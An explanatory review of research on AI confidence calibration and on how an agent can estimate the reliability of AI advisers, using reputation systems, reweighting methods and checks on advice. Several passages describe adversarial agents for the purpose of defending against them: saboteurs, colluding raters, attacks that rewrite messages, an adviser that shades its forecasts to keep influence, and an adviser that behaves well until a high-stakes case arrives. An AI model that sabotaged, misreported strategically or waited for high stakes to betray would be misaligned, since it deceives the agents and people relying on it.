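A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the maintenance agent asks whether a bearing is worn and the adviser gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, that number can serve as its confidence. For longer answers, *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This measures how likely the model was to use those exact words, so a model that is certain of the fault but could describe it in five ways will look unsure. Many commercial providers also withhold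 these probabilities.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with any provider and takes a single query. But the number is generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. A model's internal state may also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside several models that is almost unrelated to the confidence they express.

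Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times and count how often it gives each answer. If eight of the ten answers agree, the confidence in that answer is 80%. This takes ten times as much compute and measures how consistent the answers are, so it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

One can also train a separate model to predict whether the adviser's answers are correct, using either the answers or the adviser's internal activations. This predictor must learn from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, and it may fail on unfamiliar questions.

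Researchers now usually measure a language model's confidence by asking it for a number, where they once preferred to use the probabilities it assigns to tokens. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) summarises the early findings that explain this change. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities were fairly well calibrated in models trained only to predict text. Calibration got worse when developers trained models further to give answers that people rated highly. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that, on factual questions, these further-trained models' stated numbers were better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared prompting strategies and found modest gains, but the overconfidence persisted. These findings come from models that are now several generations old.

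### Answering questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that no one could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, when saying 50% every time would have earned it 0.25.

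These scores reflect more than calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% each time. Its lower score shows that it was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, too cautious, since its average confidence was below its accuracy in all four categories. On short questions, some models from early 2026 were not overconfident at all, while others released at about the same time were badly overconfident.

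### Judging long tasks and plans

Models do much worse at predicting whether a long task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. Other agents estimated the chance of success before the work began, having seen only the task and the existing code.

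| Model | Average estimate after review | Actual success | Separation before the work | Separation after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Separation here is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. For all three models, separation was slightly better for estimates made before the repair than for those made after seeing it finished, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell at least as far in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed.

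*Last Step Matters* (2026) describes a similar problem in long research tasks. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so an agent's confidence midway through a task may not match the outcome.

Overconfidence can lead to bad decisions even when an agent reasons well from its estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let models decide whether to take on tasks where failure was costly. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After failing, some models lowered their estimates and made better decisions, while others did not.

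An agent can also misjudge whether a plan could work. Suppose a planning agent proposes to find the cause of a vibration by searching the temperature logs. Every search runs without error, but the logs do not contain the answer. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, ICML, 2026) calls this epistemic miscalibration in planning, a mismatch between the agent's judgement that a plan is feasible, given what it knows so far, and whether the plan is feasible given all the facts. No error message reveals the mismatch, and new information can later hide it again.

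Their remedy uses three agents with different memories. The planner remembers failed steps, the diagnoser remembers successful ones, and the executor remembers everything. The planner proposes nine next steps, and each agent scores them from 1 to 5 and predicts how the other two would score them. The system chooses the plan with the highest average value of

log(own score) − log(average score predicted for the others)

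If the planner preferred a different plan, the diagnoser writes a warning into the planner's memory for later rounds.

Average success on six question-answering benchmarks rose from 36.5% to 46.3%, compared with 41.6% for rolling back to an earlier step and planning again. But Wang and colleagues measured task success, not calibration error, so the gain does not show that the agents judged feasibility more accurately. The formula is also an odd way to measure whether a plan's scores stay stable across agents, which is what they want. A plan that all three agents score 5 and expect the others to score 5 gets zero, while one that all three score 2 and expect the others to score 1 gets 0.69 and is chosen. Without the warnings, this selection rule lowered success on one benchmark from 40% to 37%; with them, success rose to 52%.

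### Two debaters who both expect to win

All these tests depend on knowing which answers were right. Prasad and Nguyen found a way to detect overconfidence without that knowledge. They arranged 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round, and after each speech the model that gave it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Since exactly one side wins, a model with no reason to think it is the stronger debater should start at 50%.

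In Prasad and Nguyen's debates between language models, the models' opening bets on their own chance of winning averaged 72.9%. The average rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches, even though by then each model had read its opponent's earlier arguments. When models debated copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told these models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50% but still rose to 57.1%.

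Exactly one side wins each debate, so debaters win half the time on average, whatever the judge decides. If they were calibrated, the two bets in a debate would add up to 100% on average. The closing bets added up to 167%, so the models overstated their chances by an average of 33 percentage points.

When two debaters' stated chances of winning add up to more than 100% in a single debate, that is weaker evidence of overconfidence. Calibrated debaters who have seen different evidence can both be optimistic in the same debate, provided that both are pessimistic in others. But they can both claim at least a 75% chance in no more than one-third of debates. Suppose both sides make such a claim in a share *s* of debates and one side does so in all the rest. That gives 1 + *s* claims per debate, and at least 75% of them must come true. Since each debate has only one winner, 0.75 × (1 + *s*) cannot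 exceed 1, so *s* is at most one-third. In the experiment, both sides claimed at least 75% in 61.7% of debates.

The maintenance agent could use the same check. If three advisers each give 60% to a different sole cause of the same breakdown, their figures add up to 180%. If their sums often exceed 100%, at least one adviser must be overconfident, although the sums do not show which. The models in the debate study date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not describe current models, but the check works for any adviser.

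### Forecasting real events

Models given only a question and no search forecast little better than the base rate. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. All were overconfident, with expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, and only one beat the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On events after the cutoff date they set to rule out recall, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. The newer Claude versions did no better than the older ones.

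Systems that search the news and combine several forecasts are far more accurate. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms and markets. However, the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

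*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) argues that a high score on ForecastBench's market questions may owe much to the market, because the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than that price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. From January to April 2026, a team of leading bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professionals over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot in the 2026 comparison. On 5 September, an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and others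 came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

An acting agent should not assume that these results hold for every adviser that uses a good model. Metaculus entered its own bots, which gave standard models a news summary and a fixed prompt, and none reached the top ten in spring 2026. A good overall score also does not mean that the stated probabilities are exact. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four AI agents were underconfident, in that their favourites won more often than they had predicted. Favourites at that tournament also won more often than the bookmaker's odds implied, so part of the gap may be luck.

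The evidence is weaker for conditional forecasts, which the maintenance agent needs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when it tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

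### Repairing the numbers

The cheapest repair is to rescale the stated confidence using past cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling does this with the log-odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)):

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of a stated confidence by *a* and adds *b*, with both chosen to fit the adviser's record. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, for example, a stated 90% becomes 52% and a stated 50% becomes 27%. Kaddour and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews and cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. On 100 new tasks, even a perfectly calibrated adviser would show an error larger than 0.01 by chance alone, so the result probably overstates how well the method works.

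Rescaling also keeps the forecasts in the same order when *a* is positive, so the separation stays at 0.58. Because the forecasts barely separate successes from failures, most corrected estimates must lie close to the overall success rate of 35%. The corrected reviewer is therefore little more useful than the base-rate adviser.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also more than doubled the cost per review, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so rescaling the estimates would have been cheaper and more effective. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered the estimates for bad repairs more, which would make them easier to tell from good ones, but the difference could be due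 to chance.

A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents attempted each task several times in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household. At every step they stated their chance of finishing the task, and each forecast was later rewarded under a proper scoring rule according to the outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. An agent could get a perfect score under such a rule by failing on purpose and forecasting 0%, but task success did not decline. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

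Yang and colleagues tried using deliberation to improve calibration. Agents with different tools first answered a question independently. A second group then argued for the competing answers, rated one another's arguments, voted again and revised their confidence. With GPT-3.5, this method had a lower calibration error than the best alternative on four of six tasks, for example 0.055 instead of 0.092 on questions about dates. But on two of those four tasks its Brier score was worse, at 0.129 against 0.094 on science questions and 0.126 against 0.098 on ambiguous ones, so it lost some accuracy or informativeness there. Discussion can also make agents agree on a wrong answer.

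There is little evidence that any of these gains survives a change of domain. Yang and colleagues chose their first group of agents by calibration on examples from the same task, and the household agent trained on the kind of task it was later tested on. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that self-assessment that works on familiar material gets worse on other material. A correction learned in one domain can also make forecasts worse in another. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades and found that prices in political markets were persistently too close to 50%. A correction that pulled overconfident forecasts towards 50% would make these prices less accurate.

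### Recalibrating an adviser from outside

The maintenance agent usually cannot retrain its adviser, but it can keep a table of the outcomes that followed each stated probability. Suppose it has 400 forecasts from a trial period in which nobody ordered inspections, so every outcome is visible.

| Stated chance | Cases | Breakdowns | Observed frequency | Choice if the agent believes the forecast | Choice after correction |
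|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 10 | 5% | leave it | leave it |
| 30% | 100 | 12 | 12% | inspect | leave it |
| 50% | 60 | 18 | 30% | inspect | inspect |
| 70% | 40 | 20 | 50% | inspect | inspect |

When the adviser next says 30%, the agent reads it as 12% and leaves the machine alone, which costs 12 on average, whereas an inspection costs 20. The left-hand column can hold something other than probabilities, such as the share of repeated samples that agree, which would work just as well provided that the agent obtains it the same way each time.

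A correction based on a small record can be only noise. With 100 cases, the observed 12% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably below the 20% threshold. Three breakdowns in 25 cases would also give 12%, but the standard error would be 6.5 points, and the agent could not rule out 20%. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) gives a real example from 178 prediction-market contracts. Only 12% of the 33 contracts priced between 20% and 30% came true. The gap was 1.7 standard errors and the largest shortfall among ten price bands, so it could easily have been chance. An agent with so few cases can merge neighbouring rows or use Platt scaling, which estimates two numbers in total instead of one for every row.

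The agent should keep separate tables for different subjects and model versions when it has enough cases. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on geopolitical questions, its best subject, while the later Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same subject, its worst. Each score is based on only 34 questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. But if a provider replaces the model an adviser runs on, the agent can't assume that a stated 30% still corresponds to a 12% chance.

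## Learning an adviser's reliability from its record

The correction table works only with an adviser that states probabilities. Many advisers only name an answer, such as the part that is making a machine vibrate. In that case, the maintenance agent has to estimate from past cases how often such answers are right.

### Counting right and wrong answers

For an adviser with *r* right answers and *s* wrong ones, Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate reliability as

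(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An adviser with eight right answers and two wrong ones gets an estimated reliability of 0.75, and a newcomer with no record gets 0.5. The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible reliability is given the record. Before any evidence, the distribution treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This has the same effect as starting every adviser with one right and one wrong answer, so a newcomer's single lucky answer raises its estimate only to 0.67.

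The distribution also shows how uncertain the agent's estimate is. An adviser with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones gets an estimate of 0.79 with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With eight right and two wrong, the standard deviation is 12 points. The same formula works for probability forecasts if the agent counts breakdowns within each row of its correction table. If 12 breakdowns follow 100 forecasts of 30%, the formula gives an estimate of 12.7%.

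### Forgetting old evidence

As ElSalamouny (2009) points out, the Beta model assumes that each party's chance of success never changes, but an adviser's chance can change whenever its developer replaces the underlying model. The usual remedy is a forgetting factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies both of its old counts before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the counts can never total more than 10.

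| Forgetting factor | Most evidence held | Highest possible estimate | Wrong answers in a row that bring a perfect record below 0.5 | Standard deviation of the estimate for a steady adviser that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.917 | 7 | 7.6 points |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.990 | 69 | 2.8 points |
| None, after 1,000 answers | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,001 | 1.3 points |

Fast forgetting makes it possible to detect a failing adviser within days instead of years, but the estimate for a steady adviser never settles. It also limits how high the estimate can go, so with a forgetting factor of 0.9, no adviser can qualify for a task that requires being right 95% of the time.

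*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared forgetting factors on records from repeated negotiations between language models, in which one party secretly tried to prevent any agreement. Honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 91.0% of assessments with a factor of 0.9, 89.8% without forgetting, and 86.5% with a factor of 0.5. The saboteur had the same aim in every game, so the comparison is a better measure of the harm from forgetting than of its benefit when an adviser changes.

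### Reports from other agents

An agent with a thin record of its own can ask others about an adviser, but it has to decide how much their reports are worth. Jøsang's subjective logic divides what an agent knows into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eight right answers and two wrong ones give a belief of 0.67, a disbelief of 0.17 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Adding half of the uncertainty to the belief gives an estimated reliability of 0.75. If another factory's agent reports this record, and the maintenance agent's belief in that agent's reports is 0.5, the maintenance agent halves the reported belief and disbelief and moves the rest to uncertainty. The values become 0.33, 0.08 and 0.58, and the estimate falls to 0.625. The ten reported outcomes now count for about as much as 1.4 outcomes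 that the maintenance agent observed itself. It can add these discounted outcomes to its own counts, provided that no other reporter is describing the same ten cases.

TRAVOS, which Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, bases the discount on how accurate the reporter's earlier reports proved. Suppose a reporter rates a new adviser at 0.75. The maintenance agent has acted on ten answers from advisers this reporter had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and seven of those answers were right. The beta distribution for seven right and three wrong puts 54% of its weight between 0.6 and 0.8, so TRAVOS moves the estimate 54% of the way from 0.5 to 0.75, to 0.64. If only two of the ten answers had been right, the share would be below 1% and the report would barely change the estimate.

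EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, combines everyone's ratings into one score per agent. Each agent divides one unit of trust among those that have served it well. If c(i, j) is the share that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, the scores *t* satisfy

t(j) = Σ c(i, j) × t(i)

so praise from a highly rated agent counts for more. Suppose A splits its trust equally between B and C, B gives all of its trust to C, and C gives all of its trust to A. The scores are then 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. They always add up to 1 across the network, so they rank the agents but do not estimate how often any of them is right.

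### False reports and new identities

*Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings* (Zhang, 2011) studies how unfair ratings affect agents that rely on them. An adviser with two right answers and eight wrong ones has an estimate of 0.25. If an accomplice reports 20 invented successes and the maintenance agent accepts them as real, the estimate rises to 0.72. TRAVOS detects an accomplice only after some of its reports have proved false. Under EigenTrust, a group of agents that praise only one another keeps all the trust that flows into it. EigenTrust counters this by returning a fixed share of trust at every step to a set of agents that someone must choose to trust from the start.

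When new identities are easy to create, all these attacks become easier, because one operator can create twenty accomplices. An adviser can also abandon a bad record. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) note that ratings give parties an incentive to behave well, but the incentive is weak if the adviser with an estimate of 0.25 can return under a new name and start at 0.5.

Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, using a repeated game in which players can change their names for free. Players can still sustain cooperation if newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built a record, and no other arrangement does much better. An entry fee has a similar effect. In the Beta model, the maintenance agent could start newcomers with one imaginary right answer and four wrong ones, for an initial estimate of 0.2. The adviser with two right answers and eight wrong ones would then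 also have an estimate of 0.2, so it would gain nothing from a new name. But an honest newcomer would need 11 right answers in a row to reach 0.75, where two were enough before. To avoid this delay, Friedman and Resnick proposed identifiers that each person can obtain only once. For AI agents, such an identifier would have to belong to the company or person behind the agent, since software is easy to copy.

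Sarker and colleagues varied the agents' initial trust in one version of their negotiations. Agents that began with a trust of 0.1 in everyone identified the saboteur 14 percentage points more often than agents that began at 0.9, but they did not clearly reach more agreements.

### Weighting advisers without assumptions about them

The multiplicative weights method works without a theory of how advisers behave. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the agent picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. The agent then multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where losses lie between 0 and 1 and η sets how sharply a loss reduces the weight.

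With N advisers and T rounds, the agent's expected loss exceeds that of the best single adviser by at most

(ln N) / η + ηT / 8

The proof uses the fact that the total weight of all advisers is never smaller than the best adviser's own weight, which is e^(−η × its total loss). In a round where the agent's expected loss is ℓ, the total weight is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Together, these bounds keep the agent's total loss close to the best adviser's. The term (ln N)/η accounts for the loss from taking time to find the best adviser, and ηT/8 accounts for the loss from reacting to bad luck.

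With 4 advisers and 1,000 rounds, the two terms of the bound are equal at η = 0.105, and the bound is √(T × ln N / 2), or about 26. Each wrong answer then reduces an adviser's weight by 10%, and an adviser that has made 20 more mistakes than the best one has 12% of the best one's weight. If the best adviser is wrong 400 times, the agent expects to be wrong at most about 426 times, even if the other three collude against the agent. The method cannot help if all four advisers are bad. It also requires the agent to learn every adviser's loss in every round. If the agent learns only the loss of the adviser it followed, the bound is about 105 with a standard method for that case.

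Advisers that want to keep their influence may have a reason to misreport under this kind of rule. Suppose the agent scores forecasts with the Brier score and multiplies each adviser's weight by 1 − loss/2. A minor adviser believes the chance of a breakdown is 25%, while the dominant adviser forecasts 90%. If there is no breakdown, the dominant adviser loses about 40% of its weight, so the minor adviser's remaining weight becomes a larger share of the total. The minor adviser therefore gains more from being accurate in that case, and it maximises its expected share by forecasting 17%. This is below the maintenance agent's 20% threshold for an inspection, while its honest forecast is above it. Gentler updates weaken the incentive. If the agent multiplies weights by 1 − loss/10 instead, the minor adviser's best report is 23%.

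In 2020, Freeman, Pennock, Podimata and Vaughan removed it with a different update:

new share = old share × (1 + η × (average loss − own loss))

The average weights each adviser's loss by its share, so the shares still add up to 1. The other advisers' losses now raise or lower an adviser's share by an amount it cannot influence, so under a proper scoring rule it does best by reporting what it believes. The excess loss still grows only as √(T × ln N). The proof of honesty covers advisers that care about the next round's share. For advisers that plan further ahead, there is another honest method whose average excess loss declined in experiments, but it has not been proved that this always happens.

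### Giving a language model the record

A language model may not use an adviser's record even when it can read it as text. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave small models five earlier rounds of answers from two peers, one always right and one always wrong, followed by a new question with both peers' answers and reasoning. After reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5-3B answered 86.5% of the mathematics questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues then reversed the peers' roles for the new question only. A model that relied on the record would have followed the wrong peer, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%, and on programming questions it rose slightly. The model had learned to evaluate the new answers themselves, with little regard for which peer had given them.

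Their remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, has two stages. In the first, the model receives only the history, describes each peer's reliability and names the most reliable peer. In the second, it receives this description, the new question and the peers' answers to it. During training, the model receives one reward for naming the right peer and another for giving the right final answer. Accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 86.5% to 100%. When Zhou and colleagues used both rewards without separating the stages, accuracy fell to 75.7%, because the model used clues in the current answers to identify the reliable peer.

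They also tested larger models without training them. In a hostile setting, one of four peers always justified the correct answer and three gave subtly altered wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 90% to 100% when the peers gave only their answers. When the peers were ordinary models of different strengths, the same change lowered its accuracy from 90% to 85%. Each figure comes from 40 questions, so a 5-point difference is two questions.

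Five rounds are enough to tell a peer that is always right from peers that are always wrong, but far too few to detect realistic differences in reliability. If one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the worse one will match or beat the better one's record over five rounds 36% of the time.

### When accurate trust does not improve the outcome

The TASMAN negotiations, studied by Sarker and colleagues, show another gap between recognising a reliable party and acting on that recognition. Five parties, one of them a saboteur, played 20 games in sequence, each about a different project. Each deal covered five issues and needed four votes. Every game contained a deal that all four honest parties could accept, so they could always have outvoted the saboteur. After each game, every agent updated its trust in the others by one of three methods: reporting good and bad conduct to a program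 that applied the Beta formula, scoring the others on a fixed list of behaviours, or using its own criteria.

The Beta method identified the saboteur in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments in the main setting, and was the only method above 89% for both of the study's main models. Yet giving agents these trust scores without explaining how to use them never significantly raised the rate of agreement. In groups with one hard bargainer, agents based on Grok 4.1 Fast agreed in 45.5% of games without trust scores and in 35.5% with the Beta scores. When Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use the Beta scores in proposals and votes, agreement rose to 66.0%. The same instructions with random scores produced no significant gain, so the agents needed both accurate scores and instructions for using them.

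Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur most accurately but gained less. In about 90% of their failed games in groups with two hard bargainers, one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted down a deal that every honest party could have accepted. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the saboteur but almost never noticed that this made its own vote decisive. These results come from models chosen partly because they had room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning switched on, already reached agreement in about 95% of games without trust scores.

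The scores also show two problems with reputation. The Beta method left the saboteur's score between 0.42 and 0.51 because agents recorded little clear misconduct, so a genuine newcomer with a score of 0.5 would have looked about as suspicious. When Grok agents had instructions and chose their own criteria, hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust of 0.56, while more accommodating agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers tended to see its constant refusals as predictable and therefore reliable. An honest report about an adviser may therefore mislead an agent that wants something different from that adviser.

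### Deciding whether to consult at all

An agent gains little from ranking its advisers if none of them is more reliable than the agent itself. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) therefore estimates the reliability of both the agent and its advisers on each question. For each source, whether agent or adviser, it adds a score for past performance on similar questions to a score for the content of the current answer, then converts the sum to a probability that the answer is correct. It updates these scores by Bayesian regression whenever someone verifies an answer. A source without a record starts at 0.5, as in the Beta model.

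The acting agent then compares two numbers. Let κ be its chance of being right alone, T the estimated reliability of the best adviser, ρ its accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses to bad advice. Consulting gives an expected accuracy of

T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

With κ = 0.7, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, consulting is worthwhile only if T is above 0.5. If the agent alone is right 85% of the time, T has to exceed 0.8. When the agent does consult, the method reduces the model's attention to each less reliable adviser's answer. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which many commercial providers do not give.

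Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of six advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On the harder group of benchmarks, Qwen3-14B was right 66.5% of the time alone. When it always read the advisers' answers but had no record of their reliability, its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 50.6% as the share of replaced answers rose from none to all. With BaRe-Mem, its accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 68.6%, and the share of questions on which it consulted advisers fell from 90% to 21%. Without the option to answer alone, BaRe-Mem's reliability estimates still helped, but accuracy eventually fell below that of the unaided model. Verified outcomes for about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, were enough for a clear improvement.

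### Judging the contribution or the message

If nobody can verify the outcomes, another model may have to mark the answers. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, had a judge, GPT-4o mini, score each team answer between −1 and 1 and estimate how much each agent had contributed to it. Each agent's credibility then changed as follows:

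new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × team score)

A coordinator saw these credibilities when it combined the agents' answers. In teams of five with three saboteurs, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%. However, simple majority voting did better than credibility scoring across those problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the judge's estimates of contribution, and observed that saboteurs sometimes switched to the correct answer during discussion. Replacing the judge with the much weaker Llama 3.2-3B cut Qwen's accuracy by 54%. Another weakness of the formula is that an honest agent gains no credibility for being right when the others overrule it.

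In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) start by judging each message without considering who sent it. They built a dataset of over 20,000 messages, most with exactly one fault: a false claim, a contradiction, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording or poor language. They fed each message to Llama-3.1-8B, measured how strongly each of its attention heads (components that link parts of a text) responded, and trained a simple classifier for each fault. They also used a search engine to help check doubtful facts. In simulated attacks on teams of agents, the system flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in attack-free runs that ended in a correct answer. Asking a language model to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones.

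This method works on a stranger's first message, when a record-based estimate is still 0.5, but it can miss a wrong answer that is clear, relevant and consistent. He and colleagues also kept a record of flagged messages and removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. On one set of questions, an attack that rewrote messages in transit between agents succeeded 90.3% of the time without protection, 20.8% with message checks alone and 1.8% with the record added. The rule removed every attacker and no honest agent, but these attackers misbehaved persistently. An attacker that corrupted every second message would have under half of its messages flagged and would stay in the team.

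### Where a good record misleads

Suppose an adviser has been right 80 times out of 100 across ten machine types. Keeping a separate record for each type prevents its success with pumps from counting toward its reliability on conveyor belts. But each record then holds only about ten outcomes, and the standard deviation of each estimate rises from about 4 points to 12. BaRe-Mem avoids strict categories by sharing evidence between similar questions. But Feng and colleagues shuffled their benchmarks together, so their test does not measure how well the estimates carry over to an entirely new subject.

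An unannounced update to an adviser's model can also make its record misleading. Suppose an adviser has been right 90 times out of 100, and then an update lowers its reliability to 50%. Under the plain Beta model, the estimate takes about 98 further answers to fall below 0.7. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it takes about five. BaRe-Mem's formula gives old and new outcomes equal weight, so it would also adjust slowly. Ideally, the provider would announce each new version so that the agent could restart the record. Otherwise, the agent can regularly repeat questions with known answers and watch for a change, though this takes extra queries.

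Unresolved outcomes distort a record because they are rarely a random sample. Suppose an adviser recommends leaving 80 machines alone, of which 76 run without trouble, and inspecting 20 others, and the inspections make it impossible to tell whether the warnings were right. The estimate of 0.94 applies only to its advice to leave machines alone. Its warnings could all be false, so the agent should track them in a separate record, where the estimate is still at its starting value of 0.5.

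The hardest case is an adviser that behaves well until the stakes rise. Suppose it has correctly told the maintenance agent to leave a machine alone 98 times, and now gives the same advice about a turbine whose breakdown would cost 10,000. The Beta estimate of its reliability is 0.99. Even if the agent accepts that estimate, a 1% chance of error means an expected loss of 100, five times the price of an inspection. The adviser would need 499 right answers and no wrong ones before the agent could justify skipping the inspection. If the adviser is waiting for a high-stakes case to mislead the agent, no number of correct answers in low-stakes cases is enough, because it gave them under different incentives. The multiplicative weights bound is little help here because it is 26 times the largest possible loss in a single round, or about 260,000 if one of the machines is the turbine.

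Most of the experiments with language models used adversaries that were hostile from the start. Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing betrayal when they reversed the peers' roles for models using Epistemic Context Learning. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%. The method had made the model rely on its peers' records, as intended, so a peer with a good record could mislead it by giving a wrong answer.

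## When an agent should check advice before acting on it

An adviser with a good record can still be wrong on the next case. The acting agent can check the advice first, but checks take time or money, so it has to decide which ones are worth doing.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an adviser tells the maintenance agent to leave a machine alone. If the advice is wrong, the machine breaks down at a cost of 100. For 5, the agent can run a test that always reveals wrong advice in time to prevent the breakdown at no further cost. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, following it unchecked costs 10 on average, so the test saves 5. If the adviser is right 97% of the time, following it costs only 3, and the test wastes 2. The break-even point is 95%. In general, for a trust of T, a loss of L and a perfect check that costs *c*, the agent should check when

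(1 − T) × L > c

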